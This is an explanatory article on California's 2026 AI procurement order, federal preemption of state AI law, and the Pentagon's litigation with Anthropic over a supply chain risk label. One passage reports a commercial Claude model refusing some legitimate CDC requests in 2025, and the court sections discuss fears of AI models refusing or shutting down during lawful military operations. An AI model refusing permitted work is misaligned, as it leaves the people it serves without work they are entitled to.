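# California's 2026 AI procurement order and federal preemption of state AI law

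## How federal law overrides state law, and why buying is different

Since 2025 the White House has tried to stop states from each regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in their own way, and California has resisted. On 20 March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (the National Framework). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a "non-binding list of recommendations to Congress", one of which is to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. Ten days later Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which concerns the AI that the state buys. Newsom told state agencies to recommend what AI companies should attest to when they seek the state's business, and in the preamble he called public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape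 market behavior".

The Governor of California's press release, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), contrasts the order with the Trump administration's record and promises to "use every tool we have". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest in its ambition" while placing it in an intensifying contest between California and Washington. Both descriptions are fair. Newsom chose a weaker instrument than a statute, but one with the advantage that federal law may have more trouble overriding it.

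### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires judges in every state to follow it despite any contrary state law. A valid federal law therefore preempts, or displaces, a state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, describes express preemption and two implied forms, field and conflict preemption.

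In express preemption, Congress writes the override into the statute. For example, when Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it barred states from making or enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". A state later tried to enforce guidelines on how airlines advertised their fares, and the Supreme Court held that the clause preempted them. The guidelines did not set fares, but the clause covered them because they referred to fares and were likely to affect them.

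How far an express override reaches can depend on a word or two. Courts read "related to" broadly. A railroad safety statute displaces state rules once a federal rule is "covering" the same subject, which the Supreme Court reads more narrowly. Congress can also add a savings clause, which preserves named kinds of state law. The AI bills drafted in 2026 raise the same questions of wording. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a House draft in June that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would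 combine an override with a federal power to block unsafe models.

Field preemption needs no such clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, or when the federal interest in the subject is dominant. Aircraft noise is one of these fields, so a city cannot write its own noise rules for the jets overhead. Within a preempted field, even a state rule that agrees with the federal one is invalid. Because this consequence is so drastic, judges hesitate to infer field preemption, and the Supreme Court has held that a long and detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself. States also keep some room to act at the edges of a field. Nuclear safety is a federal matter, yet the Court allowed California to hold up new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the storage of spent fuel, because the state's concern was economic.

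Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. In a hypothetical example from the Supreme Court, a federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law forbids the sale of those with less than 8%, so no grocer could sell an avocado and obey both. Courts also find a conflict when it is possible to obey both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. This second test is more open to argument because judges must decide what Congress's purpose was. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon this test, though Adkins and colleagues describe theirs as a minority view.

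Under a presumption dating from 1947, courts assume that Congress did not mean to displace a state's traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that purpose is "clear and manifest". The Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when Congress has written a clause that expressly overrides state law. Several federal appeals courts have since taken that view, as Adkins and colleagues report. One of them is the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal courts in California. If Congress expressly overrode state AI laws, California could not count on the Ninth Circuit to resolve ambiguous wording in its favor.

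All of these forms of preemption require a valid federal law, either a statute or a regulation that an agency issues with authority from Congress. Little federal law of either kind covered AI. In December 2025, Bullock (2025) doubted in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that existing federal regulations would preempt many of the state laws the White House most disliked.

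### What a president or a governor can order

Congress had already rejected the most direct solution. The Senate voted almost unanimously in July 2025 against Senator Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and lawmakers later kept similar language out of the annual defense bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

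An executive order is an instruction from the president, usually to officials of the executive branch. It can affect private citizens by changing how those officials apply the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* explains. An order's legal force must come from either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or a delegation from Congress, according to Richards (2021) in *Executive Orders*, and a later president can generally revoke it. Neither source gave President Trump the power to cancel state AI laws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also wrote that an order cannot preempt state legislation, though Congress in theory could, in a post quoted in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. Trump's order does not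 claim to preempt state laws, and it acknowledges that the administration "must act with the Congress" to obtain a national standard.

Trump could direct federal agencies to act. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and two White House advisers were to draft legislation, which became the National Framework. All of these steps depend on the courts or Congress, because judges decide the lawsuits, and Congress sets the limits of agencies' authority and must enact the draft legislation before it has any force.

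Bullock considers the threat to funding the strongest part of the order. The broadband program is worth $42.45 billion, and by one estimate more than $21 billion of that is in the category at risk. But Bullock also cites the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed that small rural states need the money while California and New York can afford to go without it. The threat is therefore weakest against California, the state with the most at stake in AI regulation.

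The lawsuits would probably rest in part on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have concluded that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Bullock considers this argument weak against the best-known state AI laws. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors local businesses over out-of-state ones, and those AI laws treat both alike.

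A governor's order works similarly at the state level. California's constitution gives the governor the state's "supreme executive power", and a statute requires the governor to supervise executive officers. An unpublished opinion of the state's Attorney General, quoted in a document hosted by the First Amendment Coalition, defines an executive order as a formal written directive that guides "subordinate officers in the enforcement of a particular law". This authority is broad within the state's government. According to SCOCAblog's *A Governor Probably Can Stop Capital Cases by Executive Order*, a president holds only the powers that the federal Constitution grants, while a California governor holds all executive power except where the state constitution limits it. Courts can still strike an order down, and the legislature can take away a governor's statutory powers.

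The governor's power to direct state officers does not extend to private companies. A software firm in San Jose that sells nothing to the state has no duty to follow his instructions to the Department of General Services. In an emergency, the governor's orders have "the force and effect of law" under the Emergency Services Act, as reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), but Newsom invoked no emergency in N-5-26. Its numbered paragraphs assign work to state bodies, and any new certifications must fit California's existing procurement laws. An analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), concludes that the order lacks the force of law. The order reaches vendors anywhere in the country that seek the state's business, but it does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts.

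### A rule for everyone and a term in a contract

Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) explains that Newsom told agencies to put safeguards into contracts rather than impose obligations on the whole industry.

Tamarack makes a customer-service chatbot for banks and retailers. Suppose the California legislature requires every company that offers a chatbot to Californians to publish a policy against discrimination or be fined. Tamarack must comply unless it stops serving Californians, even though it has never sold anything to the state. If Congress then barred states from regulating chatbots, Tamarack could rely on the federal law in court and would no longer have to publish the policy.

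Suppose instead that California has no such rule, but its Department of Motor Vehicles wants a chatbot for its website and asks each bidder to explain and attest to its policy against discrimination. Tamarack can write a policy and bid. It can also decline to bid and keep serving its bank and retail customers without being fined. If it wins the contract and then breaks its word, the state has the remedies that the contract provides, as a private customer would. This method reaches fewer companies than a rule would, because the term binds only those that accept it to win the state's business.

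Under the market participant doctrine, a state that buys or sells like a private business escapes some limits that bind it as a regulator, chiefly the dormant Commerce Clause (USLegal, *Market-Participant Doctrine Law and Legal Definition*). OnLabor's *Notable Decision* describes a court applying the same idea to preemption in labor law. The protection lasts only while the state acts as a buyer, so a state that uses its contracts to govern conduct well beyond the purchase risks losing it.

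Newsom's preamble makes that risk plain because it includes the aim of using state purchasing to "shape market behavior." An ordinary customer wants a product that works and does not harm its users, which would include asking whether the motor vehicle department's chatbot discriminates. Shaping the market goes beyond that interest. The more a certification deals with what a vendor does for its other customers, the more it resembles regulation, and courts have tests for distinguishing regulation from purchasing.

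Federal proposals have also given state purchasing some protection from preemption. Trump's December order instructed the White House advisers not to propose preempting "State government procurement and use of AI", and the National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists a state's rules for its own use of AI among those that the National Framework would preserve. But the order's instruction limits only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. It does not restrain the litigation task force or the agencies reviewing grants. Bullock makes the same point about child safety laws, which appear in the same list of exceptions.

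### Main events since July 2025

- July 2025: The Senate rejects a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes the National Framework and asks Congress to preempt many state AI laws.
- 30 March 2026: Newsom signs Executive Order N-5-26 on California's purchases of AI.
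- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release a House draft with a three-year override of state laws.
- 14 September 2026: Stan reports on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

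## What Executive Order N-5-26 requires

Newsom's order has five numbered sections. Four of them gave state bodies 120 days, until 28 July 2026, to send the governor recommendations, issue guidance or finish other work. Section 2, on federal supply chain designations, has no deadline. No section by itself requires a company to do anything.

Some law firms described the order to clients in stronger terms. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) opens by announcing "new requirements for companies". Baker Botts acknowledged that the order is not enforceable on its own but expected agencies to take actions "that will bind companies operating GenAI [generative AI] within the state". In the text that the State of California published, most of the agencies' duties were to advise the governor or give guidance to other agencies.

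### Section 1: certifications for vendors

Section 1 required the Department of General Services (DGS), which sets the state's purchasing rules, and the Department of Technology (CDT) to recommend new certifications by 28 July. In these certifications, vendors would describe how they protect the public and prevent misuse of their technology. The Governor's press release attributes this task to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees both departments, but the signed text assigns it to DGS and CDT.

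The certifications would cover at least three areas. One is the "exploitation or distribution of illegal content", such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Cleary Gottlieb considers this area largely consistent with federal policy.

Another is harmful bias, which Newsom did not define. The order covers the use of models that display such bias or "lack governance" to reduce the risk of it. A company could therefore fall short because it had no process for preventing biased outputs, even if no one had found one. Cleary Gottlieb sees a possible clash with Trump's December 2025 order, in which he criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false results. California's focus on governance rather than particular outputs narrows that conflict. But a company that sells to both governments might still have to describe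 its bias controls to California while assuring the federal government that it has not built an ideology into its model.

The broadest area is civil rights and civil liberties. Newsom's examples are free speech, voting, human autonomy, and protections against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance. Several of these depend on what a customer does with a product. For example, the police department using the software is the one that detains people, not the vendor. A certification in this area would probably have to cover which uses a vendor forbids and how it enforces the ban. DGS and CDT could also propose other areas, because the order's wording is "including but not limited to" these three.

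Section 1 required DGS and CDT only to send the governor "recommendations", so they could fully meet their deadline without changing any contracts, and Newsom could then accept, rewrite or shelve what they sent. The certifications "may be incorporated" into state contracting, so their use is optional, and they must fit existing procurement statutes and regulations. If a certification conflicted with a statute on how departments choose the winning bid, the legislature would have to change the statute before departments could use the certification.

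Vendors would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards, but this wording sets no minimum standard. A vendor with a minimal policy on bias could truthfully attest to it, and section 1 does not provide for state officials to test the model or for an outside auditor to check the vendor's account. Ropes & Gray describes the approach as self-certification and notes that the departments had not yet decided whether to ask for third-party validation.

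A vendor that lied would run a greater risk. Ropes & Gray points to existing laws on false claims and fraud in government contracting, and Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* names the California False Claims Act. The duty to explain would add to this risk, because a company that describes its testing, staffing and complaint procedures makes many more statements that could turn out to be false than one that only ticks a box.

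Section 1 may also apply to businesses other than AI companies. The law firm Wiley notes in *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026) that the directive "is not limited only to AI vendors", since it refers to any entity seeking the state's business. The words "as applicable" would presumably exempt a furniture supplier but might not exempt a consulting firm that drafts its reports with a chatbot.

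Under its closing paragraph, the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the state. A civil liberties group, for example, could not rely on the order to sue DGS for missing the deadline or making weak recommendations.

### Sections 2 and 3: federal designations and court findings

Section 2 requires the state's Chief Information Security Officer (State CISO), who works in CDT, to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. Such a designation can exclude a supplier from federal contracts. If the State CISO concludes that a designation is improper, DGS and CDT must issue guidance so that state agencies can still buy easily from the company. Law firms read this provision as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

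Section 3 covers contractor responsibility, the rules that let a government refuse or suspend a vendor because of its record or conduct. GovOps had until 28 July to consult DGS and CDT and recommend any reforms needed to keep the state from contracting with entities "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties". Newsom's examples again include free speech, voting, discrimination and surveillance.

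A pending lawsuit, a newspaper investigation or a regulator's complaint would not meet the order's "judicially determined" condition, and presumably neither would a settlement in which the company admits nothing. Under the text, a court makes the finding, and GovOps only recommends what should follow from it. Cleary Gottlieb instead attributes the finding to GovOps, expecting friction with Washington if the agency "finds a company out of compliance" with anti-discrimination protections. Requiring a court finding gives vendors some protection against exclusion for political reasons. It also keeps the number of excluded companies small, because companies often settle privacy cases before judgment.

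The phrase makes drafting difficult for GovOps. Courts ordinarily rule on whether a defendant broke a particular law, not on whether it "undermined" civil liberties, so any reform would have to list the violations that count. Free speech is an especially difficult example because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. GovOps would also need to decide whether a trial court's ruling counts during an appeal, how long an exclusion lasts and whether a judgment against a parent company affects its subsidiaries, since Newsom settled none of this. He also did not limit section 3 to AI, so it could cover a data broker that lost a surveillance case.

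The recommendations alone did not make any vendor ineligible. If California adopted reforms, competitors might help enforce them. Pillsbury notes that a losing bidder could protest an award by arguing that the state should have excluded the winner. The protest would have to rest on the new rules, because the order itself creates no enforceable rights.

### Sections 4 and 5: the state's own use of AI

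Section 4 gave GovOps and several departments the same 120 days to expand the state's own use of generative AI. They had to give employees access to vetted tools, expand training and develop a pilot website or application that organizes government services by life event, such as starting a business or finding a job. They also had to publish a toolkit on data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data a task needs. The toolkit must include special contract provisions, so this part of section 4 could eventually affect vendors.

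Section 5 required CDT and GovOps to issue guidance by the same date on how departments should watermark images and video that AI has generated or significantly altered. The section places no new duty on companies, but the guidance must follow the California AI Transparency Act. According to Ropes & Gray, that act requires developers of generative AI systems with more than a million users to provide free detection tools and mark AI-generated content. The act took effect on 2 August 2026 and covers those developers whether or not they sell to the state.

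### The rules California already had

California began writing rules for buying generative AI more than two years before the 2026 order. Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23, reproduced on the State of California's *Executive order* page, on 6 September 2023. Much of it commissioned research, including a report on the benefits and risks of generative AI and an inventory of the state's high-risk uses. It also required purchasing officials to issue guidelines by January 2024 that addressed safety, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy and notice of AI-generated material, and to update the state's contract terms by January 2025. These requirements had already changed what vendors had to disclose and sign, so Pillsbury's description of the 2026 order as a "shift from study to execution" understates what the 2023 order did.

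Well before N-5-26, California was asking vendors to disclose generative AI and explain a safeguard against bias. Government Technology reported that when the state released its first guidelines, all solicitations had to tell vendors to identify any generative AI in what they offered. Vendors did so on a form called STD 1000. The July 2024 version, the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), asked for the model's name and version, its owner and its intended use. It also asked how vendors kept the system from adversely affecting decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

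State officials told vendors at a forum that they would not use the form to disqualify anyone, according to Industry Insider — California's *CDT Issues New Technology Letter on GenAI Updates*. But under the California Department of General Services' *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (2024), a bidder that failed to submit the form faced disqualification, and the state could reject any bid that carried an unacceptable level of risk. These positions are compatible if the officials meant that a vendor would not lose the contract just for disclosing AI. The rules also applied broadly, covering a refrigerator with software in it but exempting staplers and mops.

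The California Department of General Services (DGS) and CDT invited vendors to a forum on draft contract terms in December 2024, Industry Insider — California reported. On 20 February 2025, DGS retired STD 1000 and moved the AI terms into the state's model contracts through its *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (2025). Bidders no longer fill in a form about every use of AI, but they must notify the state in writing if they intend to deliver generative AI or to use it in work that "materially impacts" a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. The State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* gives writing source code as an example of such work. A bidder that fails to report may now be disqualified, according to *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), a presentation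 by DGS lawyers.

The model terms also impose substantive duties on vendors. One version of the clause, in the California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, requires the vendor to ensure that its AI is "equitable, non-discriminatory" and reasonably well designed to avoid harm. It also makes the vendor liable for hallucinations (false or misleading output) that damage the work, and bars the vendor from training AI on non-public state data without written permission. This version still mentions STD 1000, so it may predate the final wording. In one respect it is stronger than anything section 1 proposes, because the vendor has to make a promise about the product rather than only describe its policies.

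### The veto of SB 892

In 2024 the legislature tried to put purchasing standards into law with Senate Bill 892, which covered automated decision systems. The bill defined these as software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgment and materially affect people. *California SB 892 (Automated decision systems procurement standards)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required CDT to write binding regulations that included a risk assessment, an equity assessment and a list of uses for which the state must not buy such systems. Each contract would have had to include procedures for monitoring incidents, require state approval of upgrades, and provide for notifying affected people and telling them how to appeal or opt out. From 1 January 2027, agencies could not have bought these systems until CDT had adopted the regulations, except for projects already approved through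 the state budget.

Industry groups opposed that last provision. In CCIA's *SB 892 (Padilla) Public Contracts* (2024), a coalition asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it banned all state purchases of automated decision systems until the regulations were complete. Newsom vetoed it on 20 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) supported the safe use of AI but objected that the bill would disrupt work already under way, delay technology projects, raise their cost and create unbudgeted expenses.

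N-5-26 came eighteen months later and avoids those objections. Purchases continue while departments work on certifications, and the governor keeps control of the result. These choices make the order much weaker than SB 892, which would have stopped a department from signing a contract without a completed risk assessment. A later governor also could not have revoked SB 892 alone.

### A benefits chatbot before and after the order

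Suppose Tamarack, the company from the earlier example, wants to sell a California department a chatbot that answers residents' questions about food and cash assistance.

In early March 2026, before the order, Tamarack must tell the department in writing that it plans to supply generative AI. The department's chief information officer must then assess the risk before the department awards the contract. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) bases the overall rating on the worst of several factors and appears to treat public chatbots as a moderate risk. If residents also type in Social Security numbers or medical details, the rating rises to high.

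With either rating, the department must consult the California Department of Technology (CDT) and add special terms to the contract, under the California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025), part of the state's contracting manual. CDT's model terms, the *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025), would require Tamarack to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of its training data and the chatbot's answers, share the results on request, and allow audits. Under the State Administrative Manual, the department must also verify Tamarack's bias mitigation practices. If the chatbot wrongly told a mother of two that she did not qualify for food assistance, the standard clause on hallucinations could make Tamarack liable.

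The California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) also requires the department to display a notice throughout the conversation that AI is generating the answers, and to tell residents how to reach a human employee.

On 31 March, the day after Newsom signed the order, Tamarack submits the same bid it would have submitted before the order. The notice it gives, the department's assessment and the contract terms are all unchanged. The order does not reopen any contract Tamarack already has, as Akin Gump noted. The recommendations would not change Tamarack's position when they arrive on 28 July, because advice to the governor is not a term of its contract.

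If Newsom accepts the recommendations and DGS adds a certification to the bidding documents, Tamarack would have to attest to its policies in the three areas and explain them. It might have little to write about illegal images, since its chatbot produces only text about benefits. On bias, it might explain that it compares the chatbot's answers in English and Spanish before every release. The state would learn something useful, although N-5-26 leaves open whether Tamarack would lose the contract over a poor explanation. If Tamarack had stopped testing in Spanish a year earlier, its statement could expose it to a false claims case.

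The certification could also extend beyond the benefits chatbot. The 2025 special provisions cover AI used "in relation to this Contract", but section 1 refers to misuse of vendors' "technologies" without limiting the question to the product on offer. DGS could limit the certification to the benefits chatbot, or ask how Tamarack stops its bank customers from using their version to steer some borrowers away from loans. If a court had found that the banks' version discriminated unlawfully and that Tamarack was responsible, a reform under section 3 might exclude the company from the benefits contract.

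Tamarack's older contracts might eventually change. The contracting manual already requires departments to add the current AI disclosure terms when they amend technology contracts from before 2025. California could introduce a certification the same way, without reopening every contract at once.

### How new the order is

California's order is not the first to use government purchasing to influence AI, although the press release calls it "first-of-its-kind". Morgan Lewis traces the federal government's use of this method to a December 2020 order from Trump's first term on trustworthy AI in federal agencies. Executive Order 14319, from his second term, required agencies to buy only large language models that follow "Unbiased AI Principles", and the White House budget office issued detailed requirements for vendors in December 2025. California's own contracts already dealt with bias, privacy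 and watermarking.

California's earlier rules for AI vendors did not cover company policies on voting, detention or surveillance. They also did not tie a vendor's eligibility to court findings on civil liberties or assign a state official to review federal supply chain designations. The order introduces all three ideas, but only the review of designations took effect without further decisions.

Ropes & Gray's phrase "legally modest" therefore fits the text better than the press release's headline. The body of the release is more careful, describing an order "to explore stronger AI standards". Newsom used firmer language in September, when a recital in the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) described N-5-26 as directing the administration "to ensure AI procurement and adoption protect civil rights". But Section 1 only called for advice from two departments about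 statements that vendors might later have to make.

The order could change what companies do even though it has little legal force. Ropes & Gray suggests that large companies may build the requirements into their own contracts and that smaller ones may adopt them as a credential. Morgan Lewis writes that the certifications "could function as de facto regulatory obligations" for companies that want the state's business. Both firms were writing before DGS and CDT had proposed the certifications, and whether their predictions come true depends on how much each company values California's business.

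Newsom wanted the order to shape the market, an aim stated in its preamble. That aim imposes no duty on anyone, but it goes beyond good purchasing. Pillsbury, writing for government contractors, describes the order as using procurement policy "as a regulatory tool", and a company challenging the certifications in court would probably describe it the same way.

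## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Newsom's charge of "missteps"

In the press release announcing the order, Governor Newsom's office accused the Trump administration of "recent contracting missteps". It also said the administration was trying to make companies violate their users' privacy and civil rights and deploy technology that would endanger people. The release gives no example. It names Nvidia, Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft as partners of the state, but neither the release nor the signed order names a company that the federal government had wronged.

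Newsday reported that the order followed a dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop those restrictions. The connection is hard to doubt, because Section 2 of the order deals with this kind of label and Newsom signed it four days after a federal judge temporarily blocked much of the government's action against Anthropic.

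### How a contract term led to a federal ban

The Pentagon had bought from Anthropic without any recorded concern about supply chain risk. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later recounted this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military's terms for Claude were looser than the public's, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude.

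In fall 2025, during talks about a new Pentagon platform, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

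The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about military uses of AI that are legal or that no law yet addresses, and about who should decide whether a model is fit for those uses.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

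The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's ban, Hegseth's declaration and one of the two designations.

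Newsom's charge therefore had some judicial support when he made it. But the press release overstates what the Pentagon had asked for. The department wanted permission for lawful uses, and most of the Americans the military might have watched were not Anthropic's "users". It would be more accurate to say that the government punished a supplier for refusing a contract term and publicly explaining why.

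### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

Michael also relied on an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The episode gave him "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might shut its software off, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company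 had no objection to that use.

Safeguards had already obstructed one federal customer in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model's training can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work, but it does not show that Claude would fail in combat, because the military had its own version.

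Testing may not remove the worry. Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin in July that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If nobody can fully inspect a model, its buyer has to trust the company that trained it.

Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president whose surveillance policy they dislike, but not the head of an AI company. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government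 and decline its business, but argued that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

These are good reasons for the military to buy a different model. Amodei had offered to help with the switch, and nobody in the litigation disputed the military's right to change suppliers. The courts had to decide whether the department could also designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept other contractors from supplying Claude in their military work.

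### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes with similar purposes but different wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Purchases covered | The Pentagon's, for national security systems | Federal agencies', for information technology more broadly |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
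| Conduct feared | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review such decisions |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin decided the California case without a trial. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. By then the government had backed away from Michael's claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining concern was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael had tied partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through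 the press".

She also found that the department had skipped steps required by Congress and by the department's own regulations. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any such measure. The regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

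The government's conduct made its fear of Anthropic hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military shortly before calling it a danger to the military. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Federal agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive settings. Judge Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. But Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully, and she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

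On 8 April, however, a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of military AI purchases in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

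Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Because the 2018 act refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, the majority held that the government did not have to prove a bad motive. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can present a supply chain risk even if it announces the refusals in advance.

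Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote switch in the military's copy of Claude. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Lin had considered the same facts and found the danger remote, because the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. Both points are sound, because the military can refuse an update but will end up with an obsolete model if it keeps refusing.

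The majority also allowed Hegseth to exclude Claude outright rather than examine how each contractor used it. Katsas called Hegseth's scenario of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations "deeply sobering", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that any lack of advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had argued its case afterward and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. On free speech, it found that Hegseth had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

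Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limit it to deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her objection points to the main weakness of the majority's reading. Every developer shapes what its model will and will not do, so a definition that ignores motive and secrecy could cover any of them.

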